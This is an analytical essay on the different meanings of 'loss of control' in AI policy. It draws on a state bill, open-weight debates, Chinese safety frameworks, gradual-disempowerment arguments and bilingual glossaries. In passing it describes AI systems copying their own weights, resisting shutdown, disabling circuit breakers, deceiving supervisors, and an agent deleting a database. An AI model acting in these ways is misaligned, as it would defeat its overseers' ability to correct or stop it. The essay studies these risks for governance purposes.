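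The bill defined four kinds of "artificial intelligence safety incident". One was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Another covered the theft, "inadvertent release" or "escape" of a model's weights, among other things. Neither definition uses the phrase "loss of control". Theft of the weights by a person would have counted only as the second kind, while a model that copied its own weights elsewhere against its users' wishes would have counted as both.

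An incident counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The harm did not have to happen. A developer that discovered a theft meeting this test would have had 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general, even if the thief had not yet run the model.

The rules on shutdown were narrower. Before training began, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the training, the model and all its "derivatives", which included unmodified copies. However, the model and its derivatives had to be stopped only where they were "controlled by a developer". So a developer whose weights had been stolen could have complied fully by switching off everything it still controlled, while the thief's copy kept running.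 The same was true if a model had copied itself to an unknown server.

This limit seems hard to avoid, since a law cannot usefully order a company to switch off a machine it cannot find. The duty to report was similarly limited to incidents affecting the original model or derivatives that the developer controlled. The company would therefore have had to report the theft, but arguably not what the stolen copy did later.

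Several duties had no "controlled by" limit and were meant to address copies that would later be outside the developer's control. These duties applied before release, when the developer could still act. It could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or its derivatives would cause critical harm, and its testing had to account for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

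Responsibility could also pass to anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. They became the developer of a new model, with a developer's duties, including the duty to be able to shut it down.

Finally, companies that rent out large computing clusters had to be able to shut down a customer's models. That could have stopped a thief who ran a stolen model on rented machines, but the requirement applied only to customers who used enough computing power to train one of these very large models, and running a stolen copy takes far less.

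Later official texts have the same difficulty. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in November, developers promise to be able to shut down model operations "within their control" and acknowledge the risk of removed safeguards, but also wish to preserve the benefits of open weights. The United States' voluntary safety review of new frontier models, by contrast, reportedly exempts open-weight models by American companies (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026). If the report is right, this seems backwards for custody. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that checks before release matter even more for open weights because developers can neither withdraw access nor monitor use afterwards.

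### Is open release a loss?

More than 270 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions on open models. The signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they also write that open weights "give customers greater control". For example, a hospital with its own copy can store its data on its own computers, adapt the model and keep using it whatever the developer later decides.

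The two sides largely agree about what happens to the developer, but they disagree about whether it is bad that control has passed to so many other people.

Khawam describes an episode that both sides could cite. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its hosted models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Toh and Jain could point out that people will want a developer to be able to do this if a model turns out to be dangerous, and that a developer cannot disable copies that people have downloaded. The letter's signatories could answer that thousands of customers lost a tool overnight because of an order that had nothing to do with them.

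The letter is right that control does not vanish when a developer publishes weights, but each customer gains control only of their own copy. The hospital can switch off its copy, but it can do nothing about the copy that a gang is using to attack it. According to Toh and Jain, once a copy has been downloaded, the developer can no longer monitor its use, limit that use, revoke access, update the safeguards or retire the model. Since customers can't do these things to other people's copies either, nobody can recall the model.

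The signatories' better argument is that closed models are not necessarily safe, because intruders can steal them. The thief then has the model, while most of the people he might attack do not. After an open release, defenders have it too and can use it to look for their own weaknesses. Whether this outweighs the help to attackers depends on which side gains more from the same model, and the letter includes no measurements of this. Many of the signatories also have a financial interest in open models, because they sell chips, cloud computing or products that run on them.

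Few people in this dispute want all models closed or all models open. Toh and Jain would keep small models for teaching fully open and restrict only the most capable ones to vetted users, and they acknowledge that a 2024 US government report found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. The argument continues in Washington, where the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has been urging lawmakers to preserve access (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2 December). Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the American government to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority.

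Hedlin's proposal depends on whether a developer can still influence copies it will never see again. To some extent it can, by choosing what the model learns before release. Casper and Mindermann consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data to be the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. A user can delete a filter from a released model in minutes, but to restore knowledge the model never had, he has to find the material and train the model on it.

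## When does the phrase mean that states cannot stop dangerous capabilities from spreading?

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 also recommends keeping dangerous material out of training data. Its official English translation calls the risk behind this advice "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities". The knowledge in question is about missiles and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the events the framework describes, an AI system correctly answers a terrorist's question, without disobeying anyone, and governments can no longer control who knows how to make a weapon.

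Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, trace the framework to a standards committee called TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, both under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. The two bodies published it in September 2025 as non-binding guidance, although Sheehan and Singer expect parts of it to become binding standards fairly quickly. Its successor, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), still includes "preventing loss of control" among its five principles.

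### From training data to terrorists

CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) describes a four-step chain in its passage on weapons, which it prints in Chinese and English.

1. Developers train models on a wide range of text, which includes basic theory about these weapons.
2. Retrieval-augmented generation adds to what the model has learned. This is a technique in which the system looks up documents when a user asks a question and draws on them in its answer.
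3. If nobody manages this effectively, extremists and terrorists acquire the knowledge, and with it the ability to design, make and use the weapons.
4. Existing control systems stop working, and threats to peace and security grow.

In the last step, the ones who lose control are presumably states, since the "control systems" seem to be those they already use to limit who gets weapons. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) translates the term as "control regimes". These systems suit physical goods much better than explanations, because an inspector can count drums of a chemical at a port but not the people who have learned what to do with it.

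The middle of the chain is less certain. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Non-state actors' misuse of AI and its impact on international security"), discuss tests by OpenAI and outside academics of whether a language model could help non-specialists with dangerous chemistry. The model had no classified data, but it helped people understand complicated processes faster than an ordinary search would by combining public information from many places. It could not carry out a synthesis or check that one had worked. In another test, by RAND, three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on a dangerous piece of virology.

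These tests support the claim about knowledge better than the claim about capabilities, because someone can understand instructions and still be unable to carry them out. Xiao Qian, who describes the tests, accepts that AI will not suddenly give anyone a new weapon, and that evidence of real misuse in this field is at an early stage. The worry is that a lack of expertise used to stop most would-be attackers, and that AI is making expertise less scarce.

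According to Sheehan and Singer, one of the framework's countermeasures is to exclude sensitive data about these weapons from training. But a model that never learned the chemistry may still be able to retrieve a paper on it while answering, so whoever runs the search tool would have to filter out such papers too.

Filtering training data may also be less effective when the danger comes from a general skill. A model that is good at programming can presumably work out much of what it would have learned from the removed pages on cyberattacks. Weapons chemistry may be easier to filter, because more of it consists of facts and procedures that a model can learn only by reading them.

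### A clause on loss of control with a remedy for misuse

Another clause in Framework 2.0 calls for consensus on a joint response to "loss-of-control AI risks". It begins with tighter controls on the end use of AI, including requirements for using it in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work, "so as to prevent misuse". A reader of the *International AI Safety Report* would expect something about shutting down a runaway system.

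"End use" is a term from export control. A firm that sells an industrial pump abroad may have to find out whether the buyer runs a dairy or a weapons plant, because the same pump would suit both. For AI, an end-use check means asking what a customer wants the system for and refusing if the answer is alarming. The supplier must therefore be able to refuse. The check could work for a model that runs on a company's own computers, but the developer of an open-weight model has no contact with most of the people who use it, and many of China's best models have open weights.

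The rest of the clause, as CISS quotes it, is broader. It calls for international agreement on principles for trustworthy AI, and for developers to test regularly whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control. The Chinese text has an extra word, *jishu* (技术), which makes this a risk of "technical" loss of control. The drafters may have used the word to distinguish failures of the system itself from the spread of weapons knowledge, but one adjective is weak evidence of that.

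Framework 2.0 uses one phrase for both dangers, but its drafters knew they were different. They list AI escaping human control as a separate risk with its own remedy. Sheehan and Singer mention circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer of the framework, gave two examples of the existential risks it covers: people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction "or" AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour.

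This usage is not standard among Chinese officials and experts. *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, summarised the 2024 version of the framework as listing "misuse" in fields such as biological weapons. Lu and colleagues used *lanyong* (滥用), "misuse", in their title. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, published safety tests for AI models that, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, list loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains as separate items.

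### Weaponisation, misuse and loss of control in English

English-language texts mostly distinguish between the two. A 2024 action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI, commissioned by the US State Department, divided catastrophic risks from advanced AI into weaponisation, in which people use AI to do harm, and loss of control, in which developers can no longer control an AI system that is more capable than they are.

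Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a similar distinction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They use "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear policy, to mean keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and they discuss loss of control as a separate threat. They also argue that a government should fear a rival's advanced AI whether or not the rival can control it, because an uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone and a controlled one may make the rival strong enough to threaten everyone else. On this view, a state can lose its power to limit a capability because another state has kept control of its AI.

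Rules and company policies make the same division. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the EU Code of Practice's four kinds of systemic risk, two of which are weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has separate domains for chemical and biological risks and for loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts weapons of mass destruction under "misuse" and deals with misalignment in the next section. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, scientists from several countries make the distinction with the word "or", referring to "loss of human control or malicious use".

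This makes the heading in Framework 2.0 unusual. Someone who searched English texts for "loss of control" would miss nearly everything governments say about terrorists and AI, because they discuss that subject under another name.

### The disputes over distillation and chips

In 2026 the United States and China argued a great deal about who may have advanced AI. One dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company might send an American model millions of questions, save the answers and train its own model to answer the same way. The company never obtains the weights, so the American developer still has custody of its model, which has done only what a paying customer asked.

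Americans grew more anxious in July when Kimi K3 arrived, a large Chinese model that can compete with the latest models from leading US laboratories, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, as Trivium China discussed on its podcast.

The other dispute is about chips. The United States restricts the computing hardware China can buy. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, considers Beijing's support for open weights partly a hedge against those restrictions.

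Both disputes fit loss of control over proliferation well. In each, a government is trying to limit who has a capability and fears that it can't. Yet accounts of the two disputes use other words, such as "distillation", "sanctions" and "export bans". Chatham House describes the debate "from Beijing to DC" in terms of sovereignty, dependence, intellectual property theft and export controls, and focuses on who is winning. These accounts are press reports and commentary, so some official may have called either dispute a loss of control, but it is evidently not the usual name. One likely reason is that a government that wants to impose sanctions needs a culprit, which "theft" implies and "loss of control" doesn't.

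The same goes for the subject on which the two governments seem closest. ClawdBytes (2026), a news site, reported that Bessent told CNBC in May about talks with Beijing on an AI safety protocol. It described the aim as preventing "non-state actors" from getting access to the most advanced models. Framework 2.0 raises almost exactly the same fear under its weapons heading, but the news report describes it in terms of access.

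Framework 2.0 is concerned with extremists, but US chip controls have a different target. Sun Chenghao, who contributed a chapter to the collection by Lu and colleagues, thinks the best-known export controls serve mainly to win a technological competition, though he grants they also make it somewhat harder for unidentified users to obtain capable models. He would put capable models under multilateral export controls and have cloud companies check who is training large models on their machines.

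China has also been considering limits on its own exports. Reuters reported in July that its Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, and CNAS (2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release. Beijing has since announced draft export controls. CNAS sees them as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models, but Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China* in October that they did not mean the end of open weights. If Chinese companies keep publishing weights, American limits on the chips they can buy will do little to keep their models from criminals who can find the hardware to run them.

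### Matching the remedy to the loss

Suppose one model contains a lot of information about weapons chemistry and follows any user's instructions, while another contains none but copies itself to new servers whenever its developer tries to switch it off. Filtering the training data would have made the first model much safer. It would not have affected whether the second copies itself, though it might limit the damage.

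| Measure | Against an extremist who wants weapons knowledge | Against a system that resists its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Helps, unless the system can look the material up | Leaves the resistance as it was |
| End-use rules | Help if a supplier can refuse the customer | Do little, since the developer is already an approved user |
| Export controls on chips | May help if he can't rent computing power instead | Slow developers abroad, not those at home |
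| Circuit breakers | Help on a company's own service, not on a copy he runs himself | Help, unless the system can disable them |

The two aims can also conflict. A model that follows every instruction is easy to direct, but it is also useful to terrorists. To prevent this, developers deliberately train models to disobey users by refusing some requests. The usual answer to the conflict is that the developer's rules should outrank the user's wishes. This is reasonable, but it doesn't work if someone downloads the weights and trains the model to stop refusing.

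Safeguards against misuse can improve without any improvement in control over a system's behaviour. Concordia AI, which tests models from leading developers, reported this in the headline of its report on the first quarter of 2026: misuse safeguards were improving while "loss-of-control safety" stagnated. A government that used "loss of control" to cover both problems could have cited the improvement and missed the stagnation.

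Some measures address both dangers. Gladstone AI wanted Congress to ban training models with more than a certain amount of computing power, which would have delayed both the systems most useful to terrorists and those most likely to escape their developers. But such a limit has to apply to developers in the country that adopts it, whereas an export control restricts what foreigners may have and lets domestic developers continue.

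## When does the phrase mean that humanity loses influence over its own institutions?

"Loss of control" can mean that people in general lose influence over their society even though every AI system does exactly what its operator wants. Suppose an employer's system does the work of the staff he used to hire, a broadcaster's system makes the programmes that hold the most viewers, and a ministry's system decides who gets a building permit. After some years the employer no longer needs any staff, and the minister no longer understands the permits well enough to overrule the system's decisions. Off switches, secured model weights and export controls address problems with a particular system or user. Here, switching off one system would not restore people's influence, and an employer who returned to human staff on his own would probably lose customers.

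Writers seldom use "loss of control" alone in this sense. They usually add an adjective, such as "passive" in the *International AI Safety Report*, or use another noun, such as "disempowerment". Casper and Mindermann mention "systemic loss of control risks" in a section that defines the term as AI systems escaping control. The verb is often a better clue, because in this sense people "hand over" or "cede" control.

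*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a "gradual loss of control" in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In its example, AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live. The paper classifies the risk as unintentional and produced by many systems, which means that much of the remedy depends on how a society adopts AI and provides for its people.

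### The British paper of October 2023

An early official statement of the idea is the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, published in October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its section on loss of control names two factors: people may increasingly hand important decisions to AI systems and find them hard to take back, and AI systems may actively try to increase their own influence. The paper lists the handover of decisions first and notes that it would make it easier for AI systems to gain influence.

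The paper explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. Organisations give AI more decisions because it is cheaper than people, or at least as effective. Competition pushes them to use it for more critical work, and users tend to overestimate how reliable it is. Once production depends on AI, bringing people back becomes expensive, and it may also become risky because the AI may have changed complicated systems in ways nobody fully understands. The paper compares the result to climate change, which many people can see happening but still find difficult to stop.

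The drafters assumed that something was wrong with the AI. They wrote of handing control to "misaligned" systems, such as medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients and recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content. The second example is ambiguous, because a recommendation algorithm that keeps people watching may be doing just what the company wants. It would then be misaligned only with everyone else's interests.

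The UK government said that it wrote the paper to inform discussion at the summit and that the paper did not represent its policy. Participants did discuss the idea there. According to the government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), they thought that there were decisions people should not hand to an AI system, and that society had to work out how to avoid relying on AI too much.

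### Is the passive form still in the definition?

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 similarly distinguished passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* summarises it, competition or strong trust leads people to delegate decisions that then become too complex or opaque to oversee.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves passive scenarios, in which people lose influence by depending on AI, out of the risk it defines. It lists three conditions for a loss of control, and one is a harmful propensity, meaning that a system tends to use its capabilities to undermine human control. An obedient tool that everybody depends on has no such tendency. A footnote also calls passive scenarios "distinct". The report's one-sentence definition might seem to cover them when read alone,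 because regaining control could well be "extremely costly" for a country that could not run its banks or hospitals without AI. Casper and Mindermann use very similar wording and do include passive scenarios.

The footnote refers readers to the report's chapter on human autonomy, which only partly covers similar scenarios. Most of the chapter's evidence is about individuals. In one study, clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. These findings make it more plausible that people come to rely on AI, but they are weak evidence that a society could lose its ability to govern itself, since a hospital whose doctors are out of practice can still retrain them or withdraw the software. The report calls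 the idea that such effects could add up across the economy and politics "highly speculative" and notes that researchers have no methods for measuring it.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much fuller argument, in six steps, that does not depend on any AI system defying its operator.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
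2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Economy, culture and state affect one another, so a problem in one makes the others worse.
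6. If all of them drift together, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and perhaps unable even to support themselves.

Most of the argument depends on the unplanned kind of influence in step 2. A government that depends on income tax needs its citizens to earn money, so it has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. It also needs clerks to carry out its orders and soldiers willing to enforce them, and even a dictator has to worry that these people will refuse. If AI firms pay most of the tax and machines do the clerical work and the policing, the government can ignore its citizens much more easily. Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of the danger, because their rulers need taxpayers less.

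The economy and culture also depend on people. Firms have to pay people because they need workers, and wages give workers a say in what firms produce. Songs and political ideas have so far needed people to repeat them, so ideas that destroy the people who hold them tend to die out. AI systems can write, select and spread material among themselves, so a harmful idea could thrive without many human believers.

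Losses of human influence over the economy, government and culture also reinforce one another. A company that has automated its work can spend the savings lobbying for rules that favour automation. A government that depends on the company's taxes has reason to agree, and AI-written media may persuade the public that there was never any alternative. Throughout, each AI system may be meeting the goal its operator set.

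*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a loss of control as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of regaining it. They might still be numerous and prosperous, and might still hold elections. The paper puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but a low score describes only one moment. A country under military occupation might score close to 0 and be governing itself again ten years later.

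### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario leaves out most of what societies do under threat. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, he writes, feedback always makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people will react to what they believe AI is about to do, much as depositors who believe a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Strikes, bans, new political movements and open conflict could therefore change the course of AI long before it has taken over most work.

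This is a good objection to treating the outcome as the natural end of present trends. It offers less reassurance, because a strike works only against an employer who needs the strikers. Resistance may work while AI still depends on people, but if they wait, they may have nothing left to withhold. Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed, only that more outcomes are possible than these scenarios allow, and some of the outcomes he describes involve serious upheaval.

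A simpler reply is that people will still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of company for AI agents to operate through, argues that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute money to people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that a vote matters only if officials act on it, and that officials have done so partly because they needed voters' work and cooperation.

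*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) puts a condition on how long legal rights can protect people. Let *d* be how much an AI depends on humans, *c* what a conflict with them would cost it, and *s* the share of resources that humans need. Rights to trade and own property are enough only while

*d* + *c* > *s*

Suppose people need 5 units of resources, and an AI would lose 3 units in a conflict to take them. While the AI also depends on people for help worth 10 units, it would lose more than it gained, so people are safe. Once their help is worth nothing to the AI, it would gain 2 units by taking the resources, and people would no longer be safe. A bigger economy might shrink the share of resources that people need, but they would still need land, food and energy, which the AI may also have uses for.

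That model is about AI systems that want resources for themselves. Applying it to obedient systems means replacing the AI with the company or ministry that commands it. This step seems reasonable, but the model does not establish it. The paper also accepts that people would remain protected by any law that still binds after they have lost their leverage. Such laws may exist, since children and very old people have firm legal rights without doing much paid work, though they also have relatives who work and vote.

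*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the idea that humanity as a whole would lose power. It argues that if AI systems do what they are told, it is hard to see how the heads of leading states and AI companies would lose theirs. The post accepts that governments may neglect citizens whose labour has no value, but describes this as a way for a few people to gain power over everyone else. People in general would still lose influence, though the remedy would look more like constitutional law than AI research.

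Defenders of the wider claim reply that most AI will serve organisations, which follow their own incentives and are less under their leaders' control than they appear. A chief executive may keep her job but have little choice about following her AI system's advice if a competitor who follows it would take her market. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thought the disagreement might depend on whether people would still lose power if everybody had an aligned AI representing their interests and controlling their assets. A loyal representative could at least warn its owner and coordinate with other people's representatives, but it could not do much bargaining for someone with no assets and no work to offer. The claim that power would concentrate among a few people is easier to defend than the claim that humans would lose it altogether, because it requires only citizens,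 not leaders, to lose their leverage.

### Losing control when nobody gains it

Kulveit and colleagues do not define control. For Chin and colleagues, control means setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, a definition that does not mention AI. It excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and successes that depend on luck, such as winning the lottery. The one who sets the goals can be a person, a company, a loose community such as the world's mathematicians, or humanity.

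AI can undermine each of their four requirements for control, as their examples show.

| Requirement | What it involves | How AI can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Choosing attainable goals and changing them when necessary | Recommendation systems draw people into extremism |
| A working control loop | Sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening | Police rely on biased facial recognition |
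| Requisite variety | Enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way | Fake evidence swamps the courts |
| Goal alignment | Parts of the system pull in compatible directions | An airline's chatbot grants discounts against company policy |

"Requisite variety" is a term from cybernetics, the study of control and communication, for the range of responses a controller needs to handle whatever it faces. If people use AI to produce more false documents than judges can check, the courts can no longer reliably reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system is running them. Chin and colleagues therefore conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They also think humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI, as a town can stay dry behind a sea wall without controlling the sea.

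The definition is so broad that, as Chin and colleagues accept, people have been losing control in this sense for a long time. In their example, a farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook will stay hungry. By the same standard, a commuter loses control when the buses become unreliable. The definition explains what people have lost, but does not by itself identify a risk specific to AI.

Chin and colleagues partly address this by insisting that one always ask who has lost control and at what level. Losing control of a minor goal need not affect the larger goal it serves. A distinct risk appears if one adds four conditions: AI is a main cause, the loser is a whole society or humanity, the goals are as basic as feeding people or replacing a government, and nobody has a realistic way to regain control. These conditions exclude the late bus, and they include the swamped courts only if the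 courts can't recover. But then only the added conditions, and not the definition, separate this risk from ordinary trouble.

Two difficulties remain even then. The first is that people who have lost most of their influence may come to want only what they can still get. They would reliably achieve their goals and so would seem to be fully in control. Chin and colleagues can answer that AI has interfered with how these people set their goals, but somebody then has to judge which wishes are really their own. The second difficulty is that humanity may never have had the control it is supposed to be losing. Most people alive today have little say over the world economy. Still, governments working together set out to eradicate smallpox and succeeded, so control on that scale is possible. It is probably better to ask whether AI is reducing that control than to imagine that humanity was once firmly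 in charge.

### Why technical studies leave this out

The two most systematic technical studies of loss of control both exclude this sense. Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment outside their scope in a footnote, citing its "uncertain nature" and their method. Measuring outcomes by economic cost would not work well for a society that was rich but powerless. If AI had doubled that society's income, the cost would be negative, and a logarithmic scale cannot show negative values. Stix and colleagues describe the upper boundary of their graph as the point where humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense", but every scenario they place there is an extinction scenario.

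*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al.) takes the developer's point of view and leaves out passive and delegated routes to loss of control. It borrows its definition from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argued that handing decisions over to AI entirely would itself lead to a loss of control. The paper excludes delegation because it raises different safety problems, which is a sensible limit for a review of experiments on models. A laboratory can test whether a model deceives its supervisors, but not whether a parliament could still overrule the model after twenty years of taking its advice, so the review offers policymakers no evidence on the second question, whatever it concludes about the first.

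Evidence about whether the parliament has lost influence would have to come from observing institutions. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop measures of human influence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. For example, a tax office could switch off its AI system for a week each year and see whether its staff can still calculate a tax bill.

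## Do Chinese and English texts mean the same thing by the phrase?

The usual Chinese term for "loss of control", *shikong* (失控), joins the words for "lose" and "control". English has separate phrases for a car that "went out of control" and a driver who "lost control of it", but *shikong* can cover both. Chinese officials have used the term for runaway AI, for misbehaving software agents and, in Framework 2.0, for weapons knowledge in the hands of terrorists.

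### The Tsinghua definition

Li Qiang, who teaches military law at the China University of Political Science and Law, tried to define the word in a glossary published by the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The entry is dated 28 December 2025, and CISS posted it on 20 January 2026. Li wrote it as a member of a working group on AI terms, so it is a scholar's proposal, not Chinese state policy.

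Li found no established definition of *shikong* in Chinese writing on AI and so began by defining its opposite, control. Controlling something means being in charge of it and keeping it within bounds, which requires assessing it accurately and adjusting what it does. Li counts anything short of this as *shikong*.

Li then describes two dimensions of the word. One is that a thing fails to operate according to set rules or human wishes, and the other is that people lose the ability to manage it. The Chinese text adds that the "thing" may be a person or a machine. The English text mentions only "a system", which makes the word look more technical than it is.

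Li's proposed definition joins the two dimensions with "or". An AI system is out of control if it does not operate "in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition is broad enough to cover the agent that ran to the wrong spot for its coin, even though the researchers could have stopped it at any moment. The definition therefore treats misalignment as a form of loss of control, whereas many English texts treat it as a possible cause.

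Li also quotes a narrower term, "behavioural loss of control", from a 2025 white paper on AI agents. It means that an agent leaves its set course, with "unpredictable physical consequences". The term would cover a warehouse robot that drives through a wall, but probably not the coding agent that deleted a database, even though that case clearly meets Li's own definition.

Finally, Li borrows two tests from international law that help decide whether a state is responsible for what an armed group does. A state has "overall control" if it pays, trains or equips the group and also helps organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" is about particular acts, and Li's version requires proof that the state directly ordered them. Li suggests that both tests would work by analogy with an AI system in place of the armed group.

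If a company trains an agent, gives it tools and plans its work, and the agent then makes a payment that nobody ordered, the company has overall control but not effective control. Effective control is a poor test of whether control has been lost, because autonomous agents are meant to act without being given an order each time. Overall control fits better, but it too was made for a different purpose, and under it a government can be responsible for a militia that it could not have stopped in time. The tests may be more useful for deciding who should pay for the damage.

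### Why there are two glossaries

CISS wrote its glossary alongside the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Since 2019 the two have run a Track II dialogue, in which experts meet without representing their governments. Brookings (2024) publishes the American definitions and CISS the Chinese ones.

According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams chose not to settle for "the lowest common denominator" by negotiating one definition for each term. A shared definition might have had to be vague enough to suit both sides, and that vagueness would have hidden the differences the experts wanted to find. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024, they instead compared what each government's agencies had published about six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems". At another Munich meeting a year later, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research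 on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk, and each defined nine of them.

The American glossary has an entry for "loss of control". Brookings almost certainly added it on 20 January 2026, the day CISS posted Li's entry. Brookings added one term that day, and the other terms about risk account for the nine from 2025. The entry describes a situation in which people "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Possible reasons include misalignment and an ability to deceive, self-improve or self-replicate.

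The two definitions are similar. Both are about a running system, and neither requires harm or a permanent loss of control. They differ mainly on the coin-collecting agent, which fits Li's definition more easily than the American one because the researchers could still direct and oversee it.

Neither side had an official definition of "loss of control" to use. Li adapted a scenario from Framework 2.0. The American experts used their own words, although they had taken their definition of AI "governability" from a government text. Brookings warns that none of its definitions is official and that government policy would override them.

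The American glossary also has an entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". This can be a technical failure that sets off a chain reaction, or a crisis in which governments no longer know which of their own actions will escalate it. In the second case every weapon may be operating as commanded, so in English, too, the expression covers more than machines that don't follow commands.

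In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gives a practical reason to care about such differences. As AI systems become more autonomous, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If a Chinese officer called an American officer to report that a system had *shikong*, the American would need to know whether it was just behaving oddly or whether nobody could switch it off.

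### AI that competes for control

Chinese official guidance has described runaway AI since September 2024, when the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework appeared. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), that version did not rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. Framework 2.0 added a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence to the start of this sequence, which ends with AI competing with humanity for control.

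Self-awareness is prominent in this scenario and appears in its heading. The English definitions in laws and expert reports don't include it, and neither does Li's. A system does not need to be aware of itself to disable its off switch. The English translation of Framework 2.0 that CISS prints makes self-awareness look more important than the Chinese original does. In the translation, the developments up to and including self-awareness "could drive AI to seek external power". The original lists self-awareness and the search for power one after the other, without saying that either causes the other.

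The translation also makes it hard to tell which word the drafters used. The English heading is "loss of human control", but the Chinese is *tuoli renlei kongzhi*, "breaking away from human control", and the passage does not contain *shikong*. Elsewhere the translators render *shikong* in several ways.

| Chinese in Framework 2.0 | More literal English | Published English | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
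| 脱离人类控制 | Breaking away from human control | "loss of human control" | AI that competes with people |
| 防范失控 | Guarding against *shikong* | "prevent loss of control" | A general principle |
| 失控风险 | *Shikong* risks | "uncontrolled risks" | Threats to human survival |
| 人工智能失控事件 | AI *shikong* incidents | "incidents where AI loses control" | Emergency response |
| 知识、能力失控 | *Shikong* of knowledge and capabilities | "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" | Weapons |

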